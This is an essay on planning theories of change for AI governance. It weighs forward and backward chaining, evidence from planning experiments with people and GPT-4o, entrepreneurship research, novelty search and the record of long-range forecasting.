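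A post by 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, makes a practical version of Mulgan's point about the word "theory". It criticises a 2012 review by Isabel Vogel for treating explicit assumptions as the central idea of the method. In 3ie's example, a charity assumes that adults will come to its reading classes, learn to read there, and then find better jobs. Writing these assumptions down gives no reason to believe them. The planner needs to know how adults decide whether a class is worth their time, how they learn to read, and whether nearby employers want more literate workers. She should also ask whether many newly literate workers would push wages down.

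The post draws on its author's work evaluating a television soap opera meant to discourage violent extremism. The idea was that viewers would dislike the villains and behave better. The evaluators looked for a theory that predicted this, but the best-supported one, social learning theory, predicts that people copy both the good and the bad behaviour they see, so they suggested changes to the story.

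3ie's other example is schools that teach farmers better methods in the hope that the farmers will pass them on to their neighbours, who are also their competitors. A review by 3ie found that farmers who attended the schools benefited, but found no evidence that their neighbours did. An AI governance plan could make the same mistake by assuming that a company that invents a safety technique will share it with rivals. If the technique also makes the company's models more useful, the company has a reason not to.

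This is an objection to unjustified arrows, and a plan written in prose could have the same fault. Learning for Sustainability, a website of guidance on planning and evaluation, describes an article by Daniel Reinholz and Tessa Andrews that separates change theories, which are general accounts of how change happens, from a theory of change for one project. The remedy is to use the two together. An AI governance group can support some of its arrows with research on how lobbying works or when companies comply with standards. It will find much less research to support an arrow from an international agreement to the safe arrival of superintelligence, and it should mark that arrow as a guess.

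A diagram can also leave out time. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a research centre that opened in September 2023, published a causal graph of how its support for researchers and small organisations would make advanced AI safer. A commenter wrote that such plans tend to show a possible route but not who will do what by when, and that people tend to neglect them once written. The commenter also thought that LISA's plan had many stages for a technology moving so fast, and that its last stages relied on a single channel. The commenter suggested using a critical path plan instead, as NASA did for the Apollo programme. Such a plan identifies the longest series of tasks that must be done in sequence, which determines the earliest date the project can finish.

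A diagram without dates would not show that a plan will finish too late. Suppose a researcher needs eighteen months to develop a safety method, other researchers need six months to check it, and an AI company needs a year to adopt it. The method will be in use after three years. If the company starts training the model that needs it a year before then, the plan fails even though every step succeeds.

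LISA had answered part of the criticism in its post, where it set out what it hopes to achieve within two years and promised to check its research fellows' progress every three months. It also plans to support many different lines of research, so that they are less likely to fail together. But this variety does little to make the last steps more likely to succeed if every successful method still depends on persuading the same few companies.

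### Objections to writing the plan down

In the forum discussion, Lukas Gloor doubted that a good small team needs such a document. He argued that a research organisation should hire people partly for their ability to set priorities, and that people who are good at this think through the paths to impact for every decision, every day. When someone asked him to help write a theory of change, he wondered who it was for. Writing it felt like tediously recording what many colleagues already knew, and the result was too simple to be useful. He preferred to have one person write up what the organisation could do better. The core staff would then pick out the least obvious and most important questions, discuss them and agree on what to do.

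Max Daniel replied that most everyday priorities are responses to something, such as an invitation to give a talk or a proposal for a joint project. Other questions come up only if someone raises them, such as whether a team has overlooked a better way of reaching its goal, or how it would notice that it was off track. Daniel described good strategic planning as "a glorified checklist" for such questions. He had seen managers try to evaluate a programme after several years without any record of how participants were doing at the start. Others had discovered months into a programme that they had designed it for people like themselves.

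A plain checklist would have caught both mistakes, so they are better evidence for planning than for diagrams. Gloor's own experience also supports Daniel's case. He once listed things the Effective Altruism Foundation could try to accumulate, including money, influence, contacts with other organisations and supporters with expertise in computer science. He estimated how useful each would be in futures where different kinds of work mattered most, and a colleague helped him turn the results into a heat map weighted by probability. The exercise was much like working out which advantages are really general. It helped him identify what he thought was wrong with the foundation's strategy of building support among animal advocates while having little to do with other effective altruist organisations. Little changed immediately, but the major changes the foundation made in 2017 strongly reflected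 his conclusions.

Their views were closer than this may suggest. Gloor thought that theory of change documents probably become more useful as an organisation grows, and that writing one could help a team that lacks a shared view of its mission. Daniel had found that people with more experience of running organisations often disagreed with him, sometimes strongly enough to affect which job he took, and he had moved his view somewhat towards theirs.

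Owen Cotton-Barratt's worry applies even to a team that does need to talk. In a comment that Aird quoted, he wrote that someone's best attempt to express a plan can easily be "dumber" than their real sense of it. For example, an experienced adviser may be able to tell that a minister isn't ready to hear about a treaty without being able to say how she knows. She can either follow the written plan and go to the meeting against her judgement, or stay away and leave the plan misleading its readers.

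He also said that an explicit theory of change makes it easier for colleagues to agree on a direction and for critics to notice mistakes. He wanted people to discuss their theories of change often and openly without having to settle on an answer, and admitted that he was probably not explicit enough himself. Aird suggested a similar compromise, in which an organisation writes a theory of change and often refers to it but doesn't require every project to fit. This seems right for AI governance. An adviser gets better at judging when to approach a minister by seeing how meetings go, but nobody gets that kind of practice at preventing human extinction. People have less reason to trust their own judgement over an argument their colleagues can check when the question is far from anything they have experienced.

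Some organisations may avoid writing a theory of change because they suspect it would look bad. A commenter called ddavies, writing mainly about organisations outside effective altruism, noted that a researcher who has spent years becoming an expert can't easily switch to a more useful subject. Her colleagues may resent her if she tells them privately that the team's work achieves nothing, and they may all lose their funding if she says so publicly. Even people who began with good intentions may prefer not to examine whether their work is useful.

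That explains why there are few diagrams, but it is also a reason for donors to ask for more. However, an organisation with something to hide can publish a plan that merely sounds good. Daniel accepted this but still thought plans should usually be public, mainly because leaders think harder about a plan that other people will read. There are also honest reasons for privacy. Gloor kept his analysis private because it was unpolished, and because a table rating how useful different people would be could make it seem that the foundation saw them only as tools. Aird suggested showing such plans only to likely donors and employees, which would let the people with the most at stake ask questions.

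Valters (2013), in *Can theories of change reflect the realities of international development?*, warned that when donors require a theory of change, they may create pressures that contradict the purpose of the exercise. An organisation competing for money has an incentive to sound certain. Green (2020), in *The Hidden Life of Theories of Change*, describes first praising the method and then watching it become a box-ticking "logframe on steroids". A logframe is the standard table aid organisations use to set out a project's activities, expected results and measures of success. Wong (2025), in *From thinking to ticking*, asks whether the method has lost its theoretical grounding in English higher education, where the regulator has put new emphasis on evaluation.

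Vogel, Wood and Aston (2026) defend the method against such criticisms in *Countering Misunderstanding and Misuses of Theories of Change*, a paper for Britain's Institute of Development Studies. They argue that theories of change may have disappointed people because users misunderstand what they are, misuse them, or show "a poverty of imagination" about what they could be. According to Learning for Sustainability, they want organisations to use the method to think, learn and adapt, rather than treat it as a fixed diagram or a compliance exercise. They also offer principles for good practice to people who say they lack the time or money to do this properly, and show how these principles could work in a constrained situation, a more typical one and a novel one.

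This is a good answer to people who dismiss the method because donors require forms, since a plan that a charity filled in to win a grant is little evidence of what a team could learn by drawing its own. It is a weaker answer for a donor deciding whether to require the forms, because she has to consider how people will use them. Vogel's 2012 review, which BetterEvaluation summarises, concluded that the method works best when it is flexible and not prescribed. Fourteen years later she was still writing against its misuse, so that advice has evidently not been enough. A donor might do better to ask what a grantee changed in its plan last year and why, which would be hard to answer if the grantee had not used the plan since receiving the grant.

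### Objections to planning the effects of research

In *Rethinking the language of research impact*, Toomey, Marder and colleagues (2026) raise the more fundamental objection that research is not a programme. A programme starts with a solution, such as free lunches for hungry schoolchildren, whereas a researcher starts with a question, such as which kinds of lunch scheme help which children. She can plan her hypotheses, methods and budget, but she can't know what she'll find, let alone what other people will do about it.

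Toomey and colleagues criticise the funders and universities that require researchers to plan and prove their impact. In Britain, a national assessment rewards universities partly for showing that their research has changed something outside academia. Toomey and colleagues cite an estimate that preparing and assessing this evidence costs at least £246 million in each round. They accept that a theory of change can help a researcher imagine who might use her work. But they argue that in practice, a small group within one organisation often writes the theory, rarely revises it, and becomes reluctant to depart from it, especially if the group's funding depends on the original plan. The group may then claim too much or rearrange its results to fit the model.

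They would prefer researchers to see themselves as navigating rather than planning, and to develop what they call practices of change, the skills and relationships a researcher builds over a career. For example, a researcher might explain everything known about a subject to officials when they need it, instead of promoting her latest study. This is close to Dafoe's view that most of the value of AI governance research lies in assets other than the research product.

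Toomey and colleagues support their case with interviews of 40 British academics whose work had scored highly for impact. None described doing research and then looking for people who might be interested in it. This counts against plans in which the researcher thinks about the audience last. It doesn't show that planning is useless, because the interviews covered only people who had succeeded, and nobody knows how many other academics built equally good relationships but changed nothing.

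The best reply is that a researcher can know who needs an answer without knowing what the answer will be. HLI didn't know whether happiness scores would turn out to be comparable, but it knew that the people it hoped to influence wanted to find out, and a negative result would have mattered to them as much as a positive one. A theory of change for research can therefore have a branch for each possible finding. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether inspectors could detect a secret data centre from its electricity use. If they could, diplomats might write this kind of inspection into an AI treaty, and if not, the diplomats would need another method before signing. The researcher can prepare a briefing for either case. If she can't think of anyone whose actions would depend on what she found, she should know that before she begins, although she may still have good reasons to do the research.

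Toomey and colleagues also note that a theory of change normally requires a baseline, a record of how things stood before the work began. Researchers often can't provide one because they don't yet know what they will find. Daniel considered the lack of a baseline a basic mistake, but he was talking about programmes with participants, so they could both be right. A research organisation can at least record what the people it hopes to influence believe at the start. HLI did this with a survey in 2019, and could later ask the same people whether their doubts remained.

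The two sides partly agree on what a good theory of change looks like. Toomey and colleagues think it should ideally be a "living" support for inquiry that many people help to revise, which is much like what Vogel and colleagues recommend. *Hang on, do we know what a Theory of Change approach actually is?*, a post from the London development think tank ODI, compares getting from here to there to travelling by sailboat rather than by train. A sailor changes course with the wind but still has a destination and a rough idea of how long the trip will take.

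They still differ over how much a researcher can usefully decide in advance, and AI governance may be a special case. Toomey and colleagues cite studies finding that research tends to have its greatest impact after ten years or longer. An ecologist who studies city trees can spend those years getting to know local officials and wait until one of them needs her help. A researcher who expects the most important decisions about AI to come within five years has to guess now who will make them and what those people will need to know.

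## Which direction makes the search easier

A researcher who has to guess who will make the important decisions about AI cannot examine every way of influencing them. Forward and backward chaining are both searches for a path between what she can do and what she wants, so she can ask which leaves fewer possibilities to examine.

The terms come from early AI programs that reasoned with if-then rules. In forward chaining, also called data-driven inference, a program started from the facts it had, applied every rule that fitted them, and added the results to its facts until it had an answer. In backward chaining, or goal-driven inference, a program started from the question, looked for a rule that would answer it, and then tried to establish whatever that rule required.

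*Expertise in Problem Solving* (Chi, Glaser and Rees, 1981) illustrates the difference with two formulas, one that gives *e* from *a* and *b* and another that gives *d* from *c* and *e*. A student knows *a*, *b* and *c* and wants *d*. If she works forwards, she finds *e* from *a* and *b*, then *d* from *c* and *e*. If she works backwards, she starts with the formula for *d*, sees that she lacks *e*, and looks for a formula that gives it. The direction hardly matters with only two formulas, but with fifty she might work forwards through thirty quantities that have nothing to do with *d*, or work backwards to formulas whose inputs she cannot obtain.

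Backward chaining is easy to confuse with backward induction, a method in game theory for finding the best move. Backward induction starts from every possible ending. The player works out the best choice at each of the last decisions, uses those answers to choose at the decisions before them, and continues back to the first. In a decision tree from *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making*, moving left at one of the later decisions is clearly better than moving right, so a player who plans ahead can ignore the right-hand branch when she makes her first choice. The method requires a complete list of endings and a value for each. Backward chaining needs only one ending, but the route it finds may not be the best one, and the ending may not have been worth choosing.

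### Counting the possibilities

The branching factor is the average number of options at each step of a search. It can differ between the two directions, because an action may have many possible consequences while each consequence has only a few possible causes. If the forward branching factor is b_f, the backward one is b_b and the goal is *d* steps away, the number of paths to examine is roughly:

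- searching forwards: b_f^d
- searching backwards: b_b^d
- searching from both ends and meeting halfway: b_f^(d/2) + b_b^(d/2)

The table shows two cases where the goal is six steps away. In the last row, searches from both ends meet closer to the present than to the goal.

| Search | Both factors are 10 | b_f = 10, b_b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Backwards only | 1,000,000 | 729 |
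| Three steps from each end | 2,000 | 1,027 |
| Two steps forwards, four backwards | 10,100 | 181 |

When both factors are 10, neither direction has an advantage, but two three-step searches produce only 1,000 paths each. Because the number of paths multiplies at every step, two short searches produce far fewer paths than one long one.

When each condition has only three possible predecessors, searching backwards all the way means checking 729 paths. Meeting halfway means checking more, because the three forward steps alone produce 1,000. Working four steps back from the goal and two steps forward from the present requires the fewest paths. A planner who finds causes easier to list than consequences should therefore do most of her reasoning from the goal, but she can still save effort by looking a little way ahead.

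Searching from both ends saves work only if the planner notices when the two searches have met. A computer solving a puzzle can check whether two positions are identical. But a planner's forward list might include "a respected institute that tests AI systems" and her backward list "inspectors whom both governments trust". She then has to find out whether the institute could become those inspectors, and the formulas leave out that work.

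### Goals with few predecessors

Defenders of backward chaining argue that planning back from checkmate in chess is hopeless because of the branching factor rather than the distance to the end of the game. There are many possible checkmates, and each could arise from many positions. On this view, backward chaining works when a goal has a few predecessors that somebody can list. Japan before the Second World War wanted to stop western powers from breaking up its empire. It could persuade them to leave it alone, deter them with a threat, defeat their armies on land or control the seas. That list is short and nearly complete, so it was worth drawing up even though "control the seas" was much harder to break down further.

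The formulas support only half of this reply. Having few predecessors lets a planner reason back further, but distance still matters. If each condition has three predecessors, moving the goal from six steps away to twelve raises the number of paths from 729 to 531,441.

Planners can shorten a list by grouping its items, as in the Japanese example. In AI governance, the first step back from "humanity survives advanced AI" looks manageable because a handful of theories of victory cover many of the hopeful stories. The step back from a treaty or a law is harder because "a law" could mean thousands of different laws. Grouping them is harmless as long as they all have the same requirements. Every audit law needs a legislative majority, so a campaigner can think about how to win one without choosing a text. But only some audit laws would cover a company that trains its models abroad, so she has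 to split the group when she considers that question. In chess, a planner has to split the groups almost at once, because moving one pawn can ruin a checkmate.

Working backwards is also easier when every route to the goal passes through the same bottleneck. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (Ren, Ichter and Majumdar, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a bedroom at the end of a long hallway. The robot can set off across the house in many ways, but there is only one way into the bedroom, so it should first plan back from the bedroom to the start of the hallway. In the auditing example, the test for dangerous training runs is a bottleneck of this kind, because no law or promise helps without it. A bottleneck near the start favours working forwards. If a campaigner knows only one official, she should probably begin by finding out what that official can do.

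### What the count leaves out

A search program has a list of its possible moves, but a planner may never have thought of the best one, so the branching factor she sees is misleading as well as uncertain. Suppose there are thirty ways to bring about a treaty and she can think of three. Her backward search will look easy because she knows so little about treaties, and she may wrongly conclude that the problem suits backward chaining.

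The formulas also assume that each step has its intended result. If a law might pass in a strong form, pass in a weak form or fail, the planner needs to know what to do in each case, and a plan with many uncertain steps soon has too many branches to write down. Acting removes some of them, since after the vote she can ignore two of the three results. This is a good reason to plan a few steps, take one and then plan again.

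A backward search also has to start from a goal that somebody can describe. Olieslagers, Bnaya and colleagues (2024), in *Backward reasoning through AND/OR trees to solve problems*, point out that forward search is efficient for someone who understands how the world works but knows little about where she wants to end up. She can explore until she finds a state she likes, but she must still be able to recognise a good state, and even that is difficult in AI governance. If every known company has stopped building dangerous AI, the world could be safe, or a company that nobody knows about could still be building it.

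Finally, the formulas count only alternatives (an OR). When a goal needs several conditions at once (an AND), a backward planner has to find a route to each one.

### Experiments with a known goal

People seem to choose a direction partly by how many possibilities it makes them consider. *Humans adaptively deploy forward and backward prediction* (Sharp and Eldar, 2024) reports six preregistered experiments with 1,299 participants. The participants watched emojis lead to other emojis over many trials and learned which tended to follow which. They were then told which emojis would earn a large reward, and they chose actions to reach them without finding out whether they had succeeded.

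Participants' choices fitted backward prediction when there were more possible later emojis than starting ones, which Sharp and Eldar call a divergent environment, and forward prediction in the reverse case, a convergent environment. The same pattern appeared in harder versions where participants needed two actions to reach the reward. According to *Why people predict backward or forward*, a post by the researchers, the direction people used required fewer predictions than the other.

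The researchers could tell the two strategies apart because backward prediction has a characteristic bias. In an invented example, a participant starts from a trident 100 times and reaches the prize 50 times, and starts from a key 20 times and reaches it 16 times. The key is the better choice because it leads to the prize 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the trident. But 50 of the 66 prizes follow a trident, so someone who asks what usually comes before a prize will choose the trident.

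A planner who works backwards from past successes can easily credit a tactic that made no difference. If nine in ten campaigns for safety laws hold a press conference, most of the winners will have held one, even if press conferences achieve nothing. To judge whether they help, she also needs to know how many campaigns held one and lost.

That warning applies to AI governance better than the main result does. The participants had seen each link many times, and the experimenters told them the goal. It is also unclear whether AI governance is divergent or convergent. A funder with five possible grants and countless possible futures seems to face a divergent problem, which favours working backwards. But if her goal is just that humanity survives, many different actions today might contribute to it, and the problem begins to look convergent.

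The rule may depend on what the predictions are for. In the simulations in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (2020), backward models worked well where many states led into a few, and forward models suited the opposite structure. This nearly reverses Sharp and Eldar's pairing, but the simulations measured how accurately a program estimated the value of each state, while Sharp and Eldar considered how few predictions a person needs to make a choice. In Medical Xpress' *Humans employ forward and backward prediction strategies adaptively in different situations* (2024), Sharp acknowledges that AI simulations have found an advantage for backward planning on a different principle from his own, and says that a single model explaining both would be useful. Without such a model, the fact that the future seems to branch more than the past is not enough reason to choose a strategy for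 AI governance.

Olieslagers and colleagues studied longer chains using Rush Hour, a sliding puzzle in which the player moves cars out of the way until a red car can leave the board. They recruited 42 people online and offered them 70 puzzles, the hardest of which took at least 14 moves. For each position, the researchers drew a tree that worked backwards from freeing the red car to moving the car that blocks it, and then to moving whatever blocks that car. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the moves players made were in the tree, though it contained a much smaller share of the moves available.

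Players also preferred moves only a few steps back from the goal. So people seem to reason backwards when they can see the goal, but they prefer to keep the chain short. The evidence for backward reasoning is weaker than the percentages make it look, because someone who planned forwards well would often make the same moves. The main rival model assumed that players moved at random until they were close enough to see a solution, and it is easy to predict people better than that. Players could also undo any move, whereas a company that publishes an AI model cannot take it back from everyone who has downloaded it.

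Language models allow a more direct comparison, since researchers can tell them which way to plan. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to find the shortest route through small networks, turn one list of numbers into another, and restack coloured blocks. On the networks, the model generally did better in a given direction when an ordinary search algorithm needed fewer steps in that direction. But it was worse at planning backwards overall. In networks of twelve points with one-way links, it succeeded in 62.5 per cent of trials planning forwards and 29 per cent planning backwards.

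Ren and colleagues then had the model swap the start and the goal, rewrite the network to match, and plan forwards through the new version. It succeeded 67 per cent of the time, although it was now searching from the same end as the backward planner. It reached 80 per cent when it made up to six attempts, choosing at random between the original and the swapped problem each time, and then checked its own answers. The researchers credit this partly to more varied candidate plans.

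Using both directions did not always help. On the block puzzles, the model succeeded 39.5 per cent of the time when it planned forwards. Mixing in ordinary backward planning lowered its success rate to 27 per cent, while mixing in the swapped version raised it to 48.5 per cent. A planner who reasons badly in one direction may therefore do worse if she spends half her time on it.

GPT-4o is an old model, and these scores are weak evidence of what AI systems can do in 2026. But they show that a searcher can do badly in a direction that in principle requires less search. Something similar may be true of people who work on policy, who can look up what a particular law did more easily than they can list everything that might have produced a particular result. They can't copy the model's solution exactly, because it requires every step to be reversible. The model could also check a finished plan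 against the puzzle's rules, but no such rules exist for a plan to prevent human extinction.

### Experts who work forwards

Physics experiments have linked working backwards with inexperience. Chi and colleagues describe a study by Simon and Simon of one expert and one novice solving problems about motion in a straight line. The expert, who was about four times as fast, worked forwards from the quantities given in the problem, while the novice started from the unknown quantity and looked for an equation that contained it. In *Models of competence in solving physics problems*, Larkin, McDermott and colleagues (1980) wrote a computer model of each kind of solver, and the models accounted well for the order in which people applied the principles.

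A study of two people cannot establish much about experts in general, but Larkin later reported a similar difference in speed between her own experts and novices. Another of her models suggests that working forwards is a result of expertise rather than its cause. The model begins by working backwards. Whenever it uses an equation to find a quantity, it stores a rule for finding that quantity directly the next time, and after enough problems it works forwards. A novice advised to start from the given quantities would still lack these rules.

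When the problems became harder, experts also stopped working forwards and went back to planning from the goal. They used means-ends analysis, comparing the present situation with the desired one and looking for a step that reduces the difference. The General Problem Solver, an AI program from around 1960, used the same technique on many kinds of problems. Researchers later found that in complicated subjects, a general technique also needed a lot of specific knowledge.

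An official who has steered a dozen bills through a legislature can probably work forwards on another, because she recognises the situation and knows what usually comes next. Everyone is a novice at halting AI development worldwide or governing systems more capable than people, so the physics studies give some reason to start from the goal for those parts of a plan. This evidence is limited, because the physics novice had basically the same equations as the expert and needed only to choose among them, while AI governance lacks many of the equivalent rules.

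Saras Sarasvathy's research on entrepreneurs seems to support working forwards instead, because her experts did so when the future was hard to predict. She defines "causation" as taking an effect as given and choosing the means to produce it, and "effectuation" as starting from the means one has and considering what one could create with them. *Effectuation Background* describes her original study, in which 27 entrepreneurs thought aloud about the same idea for a new company and the same series of decisions. They all had over 15 years' experience and had founded several companies, including some that failed.

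*Effectual entrepreneurial expertise* (Sarasvathy, Dew and colleagues, 2007) compared how 27 expert entrepreneurs and 37 MBA students identified the market for a new product, and found that 89 per cent of the experts used effectuation more often than causation. *Effectual versus predictive logics*, which also compares 27 experts with 37 students, adds that the experts thought of more possible markets, paid less attention to predictions, cared more about finding partners and preferred to risk only what they could afford to lose. The students tended to follow textbook methods.

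Students differ from founders in many ways besides skill, and business schools teach them the textbook approach. Dew, Read and colleagues (2018) partly addressed this problem in *Microfoundations for New Market Creation* by repeating the exercise with experienced corporate executives, who still reasoned differently from the entrepreneurs. The pattern is less clear elsewhere, as in a master's thesis on 20 Dutch expert entrepreneurs, where de Jong found significant support for only some of Sarasvathy's principles, namely starting from one's own means and forming partnerships.

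These studies recorded how people reasoned about an imaginary company, so they cannot show that effectuation makes real companies more successful. They also recruited founders who had stayed in business for many years, and other founders may have reasoned the same way but given up after their first bankruptcy.

A founder can also change her goal in a way that people in AI governance can't. If few people come to her restaurant but those who do like the sauce, she can close the restaurant and bottle the sauce. Someone who wants to prevent human extinction can drop a project that isn't working, but the goal stays the same. The advice to risk only an affordable loss is sensible for a funder making small grants to see which groups do well, but it doesn't help decide whether a government should allow a training run that might go catastrophically wrong.

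According to Perry et al. (2012), Sarasvathy argued that effectuation (working forwards) matters most in a company's early stages, and that founders move towards causation (working backwards) as the firm and its market become more predictable. Coefficient Giving followed the same order when it moved from flexible grants towards filling particular gaps. But it moved partly because it thought time was running out, and a short deadline does not make the steps towards a goal easier to predict.

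### A goal that leads into a dead end

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who study computer programs that evolve solutions, gave a well-known warning against heading straight for a goal. Their program evolved neural networks to drive a simulated robot through a maze. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that rewarding robots for getting close to the exit favours those that drive into a dead end near it and discards those that have started on the longer route out. Lehman and Stanley tried ignoring the exit and rewarding robots for doing something new.

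*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the comparison in several mazes. In the most deceptive one, rewarding robots for closeness to the exit produced a solution in none of 100 runs, while rewarding novelty produced one in 48. A third method, which rewards robots for behaving unexpectedly, succeeded in 67. Random search never succeeded, so undirected exploration was not enough.

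The robots that failed were searching forwards, using their distance from the exit as a guide. Their failure is good evidence against steering by a misleading measure of progress, but not against chaining backwards. Someone who had a map and traced the route back from the exit would never have entered that dead end. A planner can pick a bad measure whether she reasons forwards or backwards. For example, a campaigner who judges her progress by how many countries have signed a treaty may keep weakening the text to win more signatures, until every country has signed a treaty that doesn't require any of them to change. A strict agreement among three countries might have been a better start, although it would have looked further from the goal.

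Rewarding novelty is much harder outside a simulation. Even in a moderately difficult maze, the program tested about 35,000 robots before its results settled, and crashes into walls did no harm. Researchers who are only writing proposals can explore almost as freely, but governments cannot adopt thousands of treaties to find out which fail.

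## How far ahead a path can be foreseen

A government cannot try out thousands of treaties, so someone has to judge in advance where a treaty would lead. This is easier when each step resembles something that has happened before and the planner can name who would take it and roughly when they would have to act. A foreseeable path consists mostly of such steps, and a single important step that lacks a precedent or a known actor makes a path speculative.

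Many plans contain both kinds of step. Suppose a think tank wants a law that makes AI companies report serious accidents, so that two rival governments will one day see a disaster coming and agree to halt AI development. Legislators have passed similar laws about aircraft and leaks of personal data, and a campaigner can find out which committee would handle the bill and when it meets. She can't find out who will lead either government when the disaster approaches, and rival governments have never had to make such a decision together. Labelling each step is more useful than labelling the whole path, because it shows her which steps she can't foresee.

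Some distant events can be forecast fairly accurately. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual population was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was off by about 4 per cent. An official may find it much harder to predict how her minister will respond next week to a completely new kind of accident.

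Length and novelty lower confidence in different ways. A long path can be unlikely to succeed even if every step is ordinary, because the chances of the steps multiply. Ten steps with an 80 per cent chance each have an 11 per cent chance of all succeeding. A longer path also leaves more time for political conditions to change, for example if a supportive minister loses her post.

For a novel step, the planner has no past record from which to take a figure like 80 per cent. If she thinks each of three steps has a chance somewhere between 10 and 50 per cent, the whole path has a chance somewhere between 0.1 and 12.5 per cent, a 125-fold range. She has probably also left out some steps, since nobody has taken this route before.

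### Small chances and high stakes

A speculative path can still be the better choice. Suppose a health programme has a 50 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives, and a campaign for an AI treaty has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing the extinction of eight billion people. On average, the health programme would save 5,000 lives and the campaign would save 800,000. Longtermists would also count people who could be born later, which makes the gap far larger.

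But this reasoning can justify almost anything. Someone could claim that her poem about robots has a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction. If she counts enough future people, she can conclude that the poem deserves more money than the health programme. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger talks a man out of his wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward.

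Defenders of speculative work can reply that the stakes are the same for the poem as for anything else that might prevent extinction. A treaty campaign that is a million times likelier to prevent it is therefore a million times better, however many future people there are. The planner also has to count the ways her project could cause a disaster. A treaty campaign might drive AI development into secret military projects, and if that were as likely to cause extinction as the treaty was to prevent it, the expected benefit would be zero. She therefore needs what the poet hasn't given, a reason to think her project is more likely to help than to harm.

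A campaigner for an AI treaty can also plan the near steps in detail and leave the distant ones open. Britain's Environment Agency does this for tidal flooding in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which runs to the end of the century but lets planners change course as the risk changes. The campaigner might plan to spend two years finding out whether inspectors could detect secret training runs, and to stop if they couldn't.

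This deals with the poem, but it is less helpful to a donor choosing between a treaty campaign and malaria nets. She still needs to know whether the campaign's chance of success is closer to one in 10,000 or one in ten million, and she has little reason to trust anyone's answer unless people have some ability to make long-range estimates.

### The record of long-range forecasts

Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, partly because Open Philanthropy relied on such forecasts when making grants. He looked for studies that had checked old forecasts, and commissioned a new study. His main conclusion was that it is hard to learn much from any of them.

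Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts to be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate that meant. Other forecasts were precise, but the records needed to check them were missing or inconsistent. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes it hard to tell whether they were overconfident. A forecaster who is right half the time is overconfident if she was 90 per cent sure of each prediction, but not if she was 50 per cent sure.

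A long list of correct predictions may mean little if the predictions were easy. To judge them, a researcher needs to compare them with the results of a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, but Muehlhauser usually could not make that comparison. Forecasters often had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their answers. Few studies could show why some forecasters did better than others. It was also unclear how this evidence applied to a foundation whose staff wrote their forecasts quickly, often in imprecise terms, and sometimes about unprecedented events.

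None of this shows that long-range forecasting is impossible. Muehlhauser found that accuracy in earlier work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock had fallen towards chance, but by less than he had assumed. People sometimes cite that work to claim that experts do no better than chance five years ahead. A commenter on *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* thought the general question was confused, because the answer is trivially yes in some cases and no in others.

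In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts about particular cases. In 1988, Tetlock had asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he asked 34 people similar questions and added 40 about whether borders would change. By 2022 the answers were known, and they were yes for five of the 42 nuclear questions (India in one round, Pakistan and North Korea in both) and nine of the 40 border questions.

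Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-specialists. On borders, specialists did no better (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew two and a half times as fast with each extra year.

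Some people could foresee some political events decades ahead, and expertise helped them predict the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. A possible explanation is that a country needs years to build a bomb and leaves signs that a specialist can recognise, while a border can move after a war that begins in a week. If so, a planner can be more confident about steps that require large factories, long construction times or many trained people, such as building a data centre, than about a sudden agreement between two presidents.

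Tetlock and colleagues say that the evidence is thin. The first round had four nuclear specialists and the second had eleven. They had about a minute for each country and could answer only in steps of 10 per cent, so 65 per cent of all the answers were zero. Tetlock had also chosen subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance.

In 1997, the specialists' average estimate of the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years was 11 per cent, and the others' was 18 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the others. We can't tell from a good record in peaceful years who would foresee a catastrophe.

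A theory of change also requires a harder kind of forecast. Tetlock's participants had to predict whether Pakistan would test a bomb, while a planner has to predict whether it would still do so if someone intervened. Two lessons from the study still apply. Averaging many people's forecasts helped most over 25 years, so a planner should ask more than one expert about a distant step. People also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period grew longer. For example, a risk of 10 per cent in every five years may look small, but it comes to 41 per cent over 25 years.

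### Szilard's early start

People who want to act early on AI sometimes point to Leo Szilard, the physicist who worried about atomic bombs years before anyone could build one. Katja Grace studied his case for MIRI to check whether he foresaw the danger and reduced it. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, which MIRI says nobody had independently vetted.

Szilard correctly expected that physicists could set off a nuclear chain reaction, that a bomb based on one would be thousands of times as powerful as any before it, and that such bombs could matter in the conflict with Germany. In 1934, eleven years before the first bomb, he applied for a British patent on the chain reaction and asked the authorities to keep it secret. Grace could not tell whether he wanted the patent to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, but it did neither.

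Szilard's path was highly speculative in 1934. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, explains that Szilard's patent relied on a nuclear reaction nobody knew to exist. Szilard needed a material whose atoms would each release more than one neutron after absorbing one. He planned to test many materials and wanted to start with iridium, which is fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table. On his blog, Restricted Data, Wellerstein says that someone in 1934 could quite reasonably have dismissed the patent, which relied on particles nobody had observed and mostly described a device that would not have worked.

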